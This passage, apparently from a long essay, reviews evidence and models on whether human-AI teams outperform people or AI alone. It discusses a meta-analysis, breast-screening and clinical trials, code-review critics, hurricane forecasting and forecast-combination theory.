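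Having better information also doesn't necessarily mean a person should make the final decision. The participants' first estimates already reflected the photographs, so a formula could have combined those estimates with the AI's. Hemmer and colleagues compared assisted people with people alone and the AI alone, but not with such a formula. Assisted people would have an advantage over a formula if they can tell when their information matters most. For example, someone who sees that a house has a collapsed roof can ignore the AI's estimate for that house and accept its estimates for the others.

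The second experiment tested differences in capability. In it, 144 people labeled 15 distorted images with help from one of two AIs. The researchers trained one AI in the ordinary way and the other to do well on images that people find hard. Each AI was wrong on 4 of the 15 images.

| Accuracy | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 73.3% |
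| Person with AI | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| Oracle selection | 79.7% | 98.1% |

Both teams achieved complementarity, but the team with the complementary AI gained far more. The ceilings imply a φ of about 0.6 for the ordinary AI and about −0.3 for the complementary one, so people were unusually likely to be right where the complementary AI was wrong. The choice of images helped to create this very favourable situation. The researchers picked 15 images on which the two AIs were equally accurate, although the complementary AI made more errors on the full test set (34% against 27%). The experiment shows that people can use a large opportunity for complementarity, but with only four AI errors, it can't show how reliably special training would create one.

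Neither experiment provides much evidence that assistance produces new answers. On average, people lost more by making the AI's answers worse than they gained by improving on both the human's and the AI's answers. For three of the houses, the final estimates were better on average than both the human's and the AI's, but this doesn't require new insight, because settling somewhere between two estimates can have the same effect as averaging them.

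### Relying on the AI in the right cases

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) model how a team's success depends on when the person relies on the AI. They divide cases into regimes. The cases in a regime are all equally hard for the human and all equally hard for the AI. For example, patients in an early stage of a disease might form one regime, and patients in a late stage another.

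In regime i, the human's average loss is h_i and the AI's is a_i. The person gives their own judgement a weight of w_i, between 0 and 1, and the AI's gets the rest. The model assumes that the team's loss is the same weighted mix of the two losses:

c_i = w_i h_i + (1 − w_i) a_i

In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctors are off by 0.75 grades on average and the AI by 0.5. The two regimes are equally common.

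| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Weight on the doctor | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Regime 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats both members because the doctor relies mainly on the AI in regime 1 and mainly on their own judgement in regime 2. If the doctor reversed the weights, the average loss would rise to 0.80, which is worse than either member's. Even with good weights, the team may not beat both members if their strengths differ too little. For example, if the losses in regimes 1 and 2 were 1.00 and 0.50 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the AI, the original weights would produce a team loss of 0.53. The team would then do better than the doctor alone but slightly worse than the AI alone.

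A team can also achieve complementarity when both members do worse in the same regime. If A is the AI's average loss and p_i is the share of cases in regime i, averaging the first formula over all regimes gives:

team loss = A + Σ p_i w_i (h_i − a_i)

When the AI is the better member, the team beats both members exactly when the sum is negative. The sum depends on the difference between the members' losses in each regime, not on how hard the regime is overall. Suppose the doctor's losses are 1.48 in regime 1 and 0.02 in regime 2, while the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47. Regime 1 is now harder for both, perhaps because its images are blurred. But the AI's loss is still 0.95 lower than the doctor's in regime 1, and the doctor's is still 0.45 lower than the AI's in regime 2, as in the table. The same weights therefore produce the same team loss of 0.45.

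Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible in their model if one member is at least as good as the other in every regime, or if the person uses the same weight everywhere. The constant-weight result holds because the model averages losses rather than answers. A plain average of two forecasts can beat both, since their errors can cancel. If a doctor's grade is one point too high and the AI's is one point too low, the average grade is correct, but the model still records a loss of 1. The model therefore leaves out cancelling errors and new answers, and covers only the benefit of relying on the better member in each regime.

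For patients in regime 2, however, the AI raises the doctor's loss from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that no complementary team in their model can improve on the unaided human in every regime. A team could do so only if the AI were better than the human in every regime, and then the team couldn't beat the AI. This uneven effect could be unfair if the regimes correspond to groups such as men and women. But in the example, the AI also reduces the difference in the doctor's loss between regimes from 0.80 to 0.02.

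People may also misjudge how much the AI's advice adds to what they already know. If a doctor and an AI both notice the same shadow on a scan, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who neglect this overlap. When less than half the information overlaps, assistance produces complementarity unless the AI is good enough to do better alone. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and the range of AI abilities that allows complementarity shrinks.

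### AI-supported breast screening

In published experiments, people assisted by AI do worse on average than whichever is better alone, the person or the AI, so supporters of assistance point to particular successes. One of the most important is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

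*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported group worked. A commercial program scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the images themselves. They then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

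Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
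| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no increase in false positives. Interval cancers were also less common. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

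Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light during the follow-up if screening had missed them. Some may have been slow-growing cancers worth treating early, and others might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are a particular concern for overtreatment.

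MASAI shows that AI can augment radiologists, even against the demanding benchmark of two radiologists rather than one. It can't show complementarity, because no group received a decision from the AI alone. It also can't show how much the marks contributed, because the program also assigned each examination to one or two radiologists.

The radiologists did more than approve the AI's warnings. They had instructions to recall women in about the highest-risk 1% of examinations unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 39% of these women. They also recalled 169 women in the AI-supported group because of symptoms the women reported, which were not in the images. These decisions don't prove that the radiologists outperformed the AI, since a hospital using the AI alone could choose a stricter threshold for recall.

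Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and one radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many. The radiologist may have improved on the AI's results, but the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.93 to 1.04 for the AI alone and 1.00 to 1.09 for the radiologist with AI), and a full comparison would also need to count false positives.

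### AI critics for code review

An AI can also assist by criticising work instead of proposing an answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. The human reviewers were contractors from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

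In the assisted condition, the reviewer's form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the reviewer could keep, delete, edit or add to. Contractors then rated the reviews without knowing their source.

Assisted reviewers covered the serious problems more completely than unassisted ones, but no more completely than CriticGPT alone, so the AI augmented the reviewers' bug-finding without complementarity. Assisted reviewers also reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than unassisted reviewers.

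The team looks better when we consider completeness and false claims together. The researchers could make CriticGPT write longer reviews, which caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. No length setting they tried matched the team on both measures, so the reviewers contributed something that adjusting the AI's output did not. They deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added their own, so much of what they contributed was probably filtering.

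The conditions may have favoured the human reviewers, because a person had already caught these bugs. On difficult programming-contest problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from two without running the code, the critiques made no significant difference, because the critics usually couldn't find the bugs either.

Some evidence suggests that criticism can make people reconsider. McAleese and colleagues took answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless and asked contractors to review those in which CriticGPT had found a problem. In 24% of these cases, the contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless. The difference probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT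 had criticised.

CriticGPT is several generations old, so these results mainly show how people and AI compared in 2024. People and AI have different strengths on today's longer and more complex programs, which the experiment did not cover.

### Who answers for the decision

As Ferrario notes, much research on AI advice concerns settings where people remain accountable for the final decision. A doctor may have to explain a diagnosis to a patient, and a forensic examiner may have to defend a conclusion in court. Someone who has examined the evidence can explain or defend a decision better than someone who has only passed on the AI's answer.

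But accountability doesn't necessarily require a person to decide every case. A hospital could take responsibility for an automated system by testing it, monitoring its errors and giving patients a way to appeal. A doctor who signs every decision is accountable only formally if they have no time to check the AI's work or have come to rely on it too heavily.

Keeping a person in charge can also reduce accuracy. In Campagner and colleagues' endoscopy study, the assisted doctors made about five more errors per hundred judgements than the AI alone. A hospital that gave those doctors the final decision for the sake of accountability would be accepting the extra errors.

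## The case for letting the more accurate member decide

A hospital that wants the fewest errors could test its doctors and its AI on the same past cases and leave future decisions to whichever did better. People who favour this approach accept that a weaker judge sometimes notices what a stronger one has missed, but they doubt that anyone can tell reliably enough when this has happened. If they are right, adding the weaker judge usually loses more correct answers than it gains.

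### Clinicians, formulas and chess players

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the original case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would violate parole. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

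Meehl agreed that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a man goes to the cinema every week, a formula will predict that he is going this week too, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. But people find too many such exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more wrong changes than right ones, so they are less accurate than the formula alone.

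Chess once looked like an exception. In freestyle tournaments, players could consult any computer program. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 tournament with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill in managing the programs. He also wrote that human-computer teams had dominated even the strongest computers playing alone.

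It is unclear how long this lasted. Teams still did well at a freestyle event in 2014, but organisers have held few since, so no result shows when human help stopped mattering. Chess programs are now far stronger. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult programs for days, nearly every game is a draw, so any remaining human contribution hardly shows in the results.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

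The main modern evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers that qualified, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments and 370 usable comparisons.

The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation among participants. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team was 2.3 points less accurate than whatever the researchers compared it with.

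| | Comparisons | Team against better member | Team against human alone | Team against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

(The columns don't match perfectly because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each one.)

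On average, human-AI teams did better than people working alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 95% confidence interval for the latter difference runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, called this "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

An organisation that had always used the AI alone would probably not have done better than the teams. Across all the comparisons, the teams were if anything more accurate than the AI, although the difference could be due to chance (last column, −0.03 to 0.62). To do better than the teams, the organisation would have had to pick the more accurate member for each task, which means testing both. According to Michelle Vaccaro, many organisations struggle with this because they overestimate how well their existing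 systems work. She recommends randomised experiments that compare people, the AI and the two together.

The overall average also depends heavily on which tasks researchers studied. Teams did worse than their better member when that member was the AI, and better when it was the human. The AI was the better member in two thirds of the comparisons. If the two situations had been equally common, the average would have been close to zero.

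Vaccaro and colleagues also found a significant difference between decision tasks, in which people chose from set options or gave a number, and creation tasks, in which they produced open-ended work such as text or images. The gain on creation tasks was not itself significant (interval −0.09 to 0.48). The researchers suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

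Teams did well whenever the AI was the weaker member, which may be a simpler explanation for their success on creation tasks. They outperformed the AI alone by 1.07 standard deviations on creation tasks and by 0.22 on decision tasks, while their advantage over people alone was similar in both. This suggests that the AI was usually the weaker member on creation tasks. The researchers analysed each factor separately, so they couldn't tell whether the type of task matters after accounting for relative accuracy. Today's models write far better than those of 2020 to 2023, so the advantage of teams on creation tasks may have shrunk.

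Teams did not do significantly better when people were shown explanations of the AI's output or the AI's confidence, two popular ways of improving teams. The average was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 with confidence shown and −0.29 without it. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on both. This seems reasonable for explanations, which showed no sign of a benefit. The case against showing confidence is weaker, because the average was higher when confidence was shown and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

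### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of relative accuracy with a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Participants classified hotel reviews as real or fake, and in another task they classified pictures of birds. They saw the AI's prediction for each case, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The two tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

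| | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers think this happens because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding whether the AI is wrong.

This is plausible, but a similar pattern could arise even if people judged the AI equally well on both tasks. Suppose human and AI errors are independent. Suppose also that when only one of the two is right, people keep their own answer 80% of the time if it is correct and 50% if it is wrong.

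| Per 100 cases | Both right | Only the human right | Only the AI right | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 40 | 15 | 33 | 69 |
| Birds | 59 | 22 | 14 | 84 |

With these habits, the team would beat both members on birds and do worse than the AI on reviews. Keeping half of one's wrong answers does much more harm on reviews, where the AI could have corrected 33 of them, than on birds, where it could have corrected 14. A gain on one task and a loss on the other therefore doesn't prove that people were better at judging the AI on one of them.

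The size of the gain on birds is better evidence. The real team reached 90%, not 84%. If errors were independent, participants must have correctly settled about 86% of the cases in which only one member was right, compared with about 60% for reviews. If errors overlapped more, the share for birds would have to be even higher. Expertise probably did help people decide when to trust the AI, on top of the advantage of being right more often.

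An organisation that tests how well people use AI on one task therefore learns little about how well they will use it on the next, even if the AI is equally accurate on both. Leaving the decision to the more accurate member can also mean missing a large gain in accuracy. On the bird task, that policy would have chosen the unaided human and given up nine percentage points.

### How far the average can be generalised

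In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Their results therefore provide little evidence about combining separate judgements with a formula. Zöller and colleagues tested such a formula, and it let doctors improve on AI models that were more accurate than they were. The formula gave the doctors' opinions limited weight and followed the same rule in every case. Doctors who make the final decision can give their own opinion as much weight as they like, even in cases where it should have almost none.

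Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with only four comparisons the interval is very wide (−0.42 to 0.87). In one experiment, physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback that the AI used in its own assessment. The final assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited AI-written summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

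The remaining experiment, by Hemmer and colleagues in 2023, came closest to letting the more accurate member decide, but it made that choice separately for each image. They trained an AI to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. The AI classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and otherwise passed the image to a person. This approach was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Leaving every image to the AI, the more accurate member overall, would therefore have lowered accuracy by nine points.

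The results also vary widely around the average. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of this variation, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments and conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which is a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them would be gains. Among 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, 140 teams (44%) beat their better member. Adding a weaker judge therefore helped nearly half the time in these experiments, though much less often when the AI was the more accurate member.

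Another problem is that researchers can only estimate each member's accuracy, and they compare the team with whichever member scored higher. The higher of two uncertain scores tends to be too high. For example, if a human and an AI are equally accurate and each score has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations (typical for a group of 50 people), the higher score will exceed the truth by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. A team exactly as accurate as its members would then appear less accurate than the higher-scoring one.

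This bias can explain part of the average loss of 0.23, but probably not most of it. It would be larger in small experiments and when the members are equally accurate. It disappears as the gap in accuracy widens, because the same member then scores higher every time. The loss of 0.54 when the AI was better seems much too large for this bias to explain.

The gain of 0.64 over people alone may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had been more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people. They found no such signs for the comparison between teams and their better member.

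Most of the experiments also predate current language models, and the results changed over the period. The average was −0.56 for 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, but 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may reflect progress in designing teams. But the teams' advantage over the AI alone also rose sharply, so researchers may have moved to tasks on which the AI was weaker. The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted, because teams fell short again in the same researchers' 2026 analysis of experiments with generative AI.

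### Rare errors with high costs

Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal. One reviewer of the meta-analysis argued, in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about unusual cases in which an AI might fail badly. The reviewer added that in software, an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a system. A person who prevents a few such errors could be worth having even if the team is slightly less accurate overall.

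Suppose an AI makes 20 ordinary errors and one disastrous error in 1,000 cases, while a team makes 30 ordinary errors and no disastrous ones. The AI is more accurate, at 97.9% against the team's 97.0%. But if the disastrous error does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones, the AI's errors do more than twice as much harm as the team's.

Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point. They added the comparison between teams and people alone, which matters when an organisation can't hand the decision to an AI, and recommended that future studies weight errors by how serious their consequences are. These changes are sensible, but they don't test the reviewer's claim. Keeping a person involved protects against disasters only if the person notices them, and we can't tell from average accuracy whether people in these experiments did.

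A second reviewer objected to the name "weak synergy", which the researchers had used for teams that beat only one of their members. The reviewer pointed out that if a strong AI merely improves a weaker person's performance, the same is "true of using Google too". The researchers renamed the category "augmentation", as the reviewer suggested.

The reviewer who raised the issue of rare errors also predicted that, as AI improved, teams would seldom beat their better member on average. The researchers agreed that AI would outperform people on more and more tasks, but argued that better ways of working together could still produce gains. In their reply, they listed five papers that had already reported such gains.

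### Doctors with GPT-4

In a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to an hour to work through written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

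Doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to a tool that diagnosed much better than they did, but they hardly benefited. They may have trusted their own judgement too much, but they also may not have known how to get good answers. The researchers wrote a careful prompt when they tested GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own prompts without training. The trial compared typical use with expert use, so it probably overstates how much the doctors' judgement reduced accuracy.

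Teams did better in two trials from 2025. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care, where there is often no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but the uncertainty ranged from nine points below to seven points above.

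Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how doctors and AI worked together by having a doctor and a customised version of GPT each assess the case, after which the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with the usual resources. The AI alone scored highest, at 90%, though the difference between it and the teams was not significant.

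The later trials show that doctors can make much better use of an AI's ability than they did in 2024. None of the three trials shows that a doctor with AI is more accurate than the AI alone. If the doctor doesn't improve accuracy, there has to be another reason to include them, such as their access to information that written cases leave out. All three trials used models that are now well out of date, and a stronger AI would make fewer errors for a doctor to correct.

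### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

Weather forecasting offers a test outside the laboratory, with professional forecasters and outcomes that anyone can check. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and wind strength over the next five days. Its forecasters consult many computer models and then decide for themselves.

For a long time this worked well. Preliminary results in the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report Preview* show that the official track forecasts of 2024 were more accurate than every individual model's. In 2025 the forecasters began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official track forecasts in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. It also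 outperformed the official forecasts in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead, even though those forecasts broke accuracy records.

The gap then widened. According to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% five days ahead in the 2026 season up to September 6. The two were about equal at forecasting storm strength.

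The forecasters could have matched the AI's average accuracy on tracks by copying it, so their adjustments and the weight they gave to other models made the forecasts worse on average. Timing doesn't explain this, because the comparisons use versions of each model that are available before the official forecast is due, adjusting an earlier run if necessary. However, forecasts from some AI models did not arrive reliably in 2025, and forecasters had good reason to be cautious about a model with a short record.

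The 2026 figures come from a limited sample. Forecasts made every six hours for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so a few storms can dominate the average. The Atlantic was also quiet. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms there that season, and the only hurricane among them, Isaias, formed after Lowry's figures end. The AI also did well on Isaias. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

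However, the forecasters also try to keep each forecast consistent with the last, because officials may be planning an evacuation around it. When a model's predicted track suddenly shifts, forecasters usually move theirs gradually until they are confident that the shift is real. Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts had much smaller errors than the official ones, but at first they shifted far more from one forecast to the next.

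Consistency probably explains only part of a 30% gap. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were both steadier and more accurate than those of the main American, European and British global models. DeepMind's model is harder to beat mainly because it is more accurate than those models.

Official forecasters also do work that a comparison of tracks leaves out. They estimate how far a storm's strong winds extend, judge the chance of a new storm forming, and issue coastal watches and warnings. They have done especially well on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) in a day. In Atlantic cases from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had lower errors than the models at almost every forecast range. These are the kind of unusual, dangerous cases the reviewer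 of the meta-analysis had in mind. But most of this record predates DeepMind's model, so it doesn't show that people would still have the advantage.

Lowry reports that the best forecasts of storm strength in early 2026 came from HCCA, a formula that combines several models according to their past performance and corrects for their biases. HCCA was more accurate than both DeepMind and the official forecasters, so leaving strength forecasts to the better of the human and the AI would have meant ignoring a better option.

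For tracks, the center could start from DeepMind's forecast and record each change its forecasters make and why. After a season, it could count how many changes had reduced the error and how many had only made the forecast steadier. The forecasters would still make the decision, and they would learn which of their corrections are worth making.

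## Are human and AI errors different enough?

The three views disagree partly about how often a person is right when the AI is wrong. The more common such cases are, the more correct answers a team loses by leaving every decision to its more accurate member.

### How much overlap a gain can survive

When the human and the AI are equally accurate, each with error rate e, the formula for the overlap gives a simple result:

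opportunity = e(1 − e)(1 − φ)

The risk is the same size, so this is also the most that a team can gain by choosing between the two answers.

| Accuracy of each member | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15.0% | 9.4% | 3.75% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

A high correlation between the members' errors shrinks the possible gain, but if the members are equally accurate, some gain remains possible unless φ reaches 1. Accuracy matters at least as much as correlation. Two members who are each right on 99% of cases have less to gain from each other at a φ of 0.2 than two members who are each right on 75% have at a φ of 0.8.

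*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) claims that if the correlation between members' errors is above a threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better member. It puts the threshold at roughly the members' accuracy, so two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time could gain nothing from working together at a correlation of 0.80. But the table shows an opportunity of 3.75% for that pair, so the impossibility must come from assumptions about how little their confidence reveals about who is right when they disagree. The paper also contradicts itself. It states that near-perfect members need a correlation near zero to benefit from teaming, but a threshold equal to their accuracy would be near one.

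### When nobody knows how good the AI is

These calculations assume that someone has measured both members' accuracy and the correlation between their errors. An organisation with a new AI or a new kind of question usually hasn't measured these. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) work out how much overlap in errors a person can tolerate when those measurements are missing.

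In Byun and Wilder's model, a person forecasts a number with true value θ, such as the effect of an experiment, and also sees an AI's forecast, A. The person's own forecasts are already well scaled, so their forecast, H, is the best they can make without the AI. They know how accurate their own forecasts are and how closely these move with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Byun and Wilder justify this assumption on the grounds that a scientist can cheaply ask an AI to forecast hundreds of experiments, but has to run the experiments to learn which forecasts were right.

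The useful part of the AI's forecast is whatever the person couldn't have predicted from their own. Byun and Wilder isolate it as a residual:

r = A − (Cov(H, A) / Var(H)) × H

Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities move together, and Var is the variance. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts the AI's forecast from the human's. If we expect an AI forecast of 6 based on the human's forecast, but the AI forecasts 9, the residual r is 3. The person then uses H + br as the new forecast, where b is a weight.

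Overlapping errors reduce the gain from combining human and AI forecasts but rarely remove it. If the person knows the AI's quality, the residual improves the forecast whenever it correlates with the truth. A negative correlation also helps, because the person can give the residual a negative weight, as in Bates and Granger's formula.

If the person doesn't know the AI's quality, they may not know whether b should be positive or negative. Byun and Wilder prove that some positive weight on the AI is guaranteed to beat the human alone exactly when:

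γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

Here δ is the smallest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ is the largest they consider possible between the human's errors and the AI's. Var(H | θ) is the variance of the human's forecasts among cases with the same true value. The fraction is therefore the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise.

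If the person can rule out positively correlated errors, γ is at most zero and any positive δ is enough. Otherwise, the AI has to follow the truth more closely or the human has to be noisier. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move from complementarity towards automation, because the person then relies on the AI mainly to make up for their weakness.

A step in their proof makes the condition easier to interpret. The person knows how closely the two sets of forecasts move together. If the AI follows the truth less closely than expected, more of that common movement must come from shared errors. The lowest possible δ therefore goes with the highest possible γ, and substituting one for the other reduces the condition to:

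Cov(H, A) < δ

The person must be sure that the AI's forecasts follow the truth more closely than they follow the human's forecasts.

For example, suppose the true effects have a variance of 100 and the human's forecasts have a variance of 50. Because the human's forecasts are well scaled, their mean squared error is 100 − 50, or 50. The AI's forecasts have a variance of 100 and a covariance of 30 with the human's, so the residual has a variance of 82. If the person is sure that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 40, the condition holds, and the safe weight on the residual is (40 − 30)/82, or 0.12. Using this weight guarantees a mean squared error of at most 48.8.

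The next table shows what uncertainty costs if the AI's covariance with the truth is really 60.

| What the person knows about the covariance | Weight on the residual | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 60 | 0.37 | 39.0 |
| It is at least 40 | 0.12 | 43.9 |
| It is at least 20 | 0 | 50.0 |

In the last row, the person ignores a useful AI. The person can't rule out that the covariance is really 20, in which case putting any positive weight on the AI would make the forecasts worse.

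This is a demanding standard, because the rule must help under every possibility the person considers, however unlikely. Byun and Wilder note that someone who can assign probabilities to the possibilities can average over them instead, and so can benefit on average from an AI that offers no guarantee. The guarantee also covers only augmentation, so the combined forecast may still be worse than the AI's.

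It is also unclear how often a person would know their own accuracy but not the AI's. An organisation could usually test the AI on the same past cases that show how accurate the human is. This wouldn't work if the AI had learned the outcomes of those cases in training, or if the new cases were very different from the old ones.

### Forecasts by people and GPT-5

Byun and Wilder also measured how human and AI errors correlate in two sets of forecasts. In the first, they compared 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5. ForecastBench questions are about future events and come from prediction markets and from data series such as prices. In the second, they compared human forecasts of the effects in 43 social-science survey experiments with forecasts from the smaller GPT-5-mini.

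Researchers tried several prompts that might make the AI's errors less like the human's. In a contrarian prompt, they asked the model for an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. In others, they asked it to predict and correct the human's error, or to reason differently from its own first attempt.

| | ForecastBench | Social-science experiments |
|---|---|---|
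| Error correlation, ordinary prompt | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Error correlation, contrarian prompt | 0.498 | −0.338 |
| Mean squared error, human alone (rescaled) | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Combined with AI, ordinary prompt | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
| Combined with AI, contrarian prompt | 0.153 | 0.00490 |

Of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, only the contrarian prompt on the social-science experiments made the correlation negative. Even there, the combined forecast had only 6% less error than the rescaled human forecasts. Rescaling the human forecasts helped far more, halving their original error of 0.0104.

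GPT-5-mini was less accurate alone with the contrarian prompt than with the ordinary one, but slightly more useful in combination. This fits the theory, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A negative correlation between human and AI errors is useful only if the AI provides information about the truth. Suppose an AI guessed what the human would forecast and reported the opposite. Its errors would tend to run opposite to the human's, but someone who already had the human's forecast would learn nothing from the AI's.

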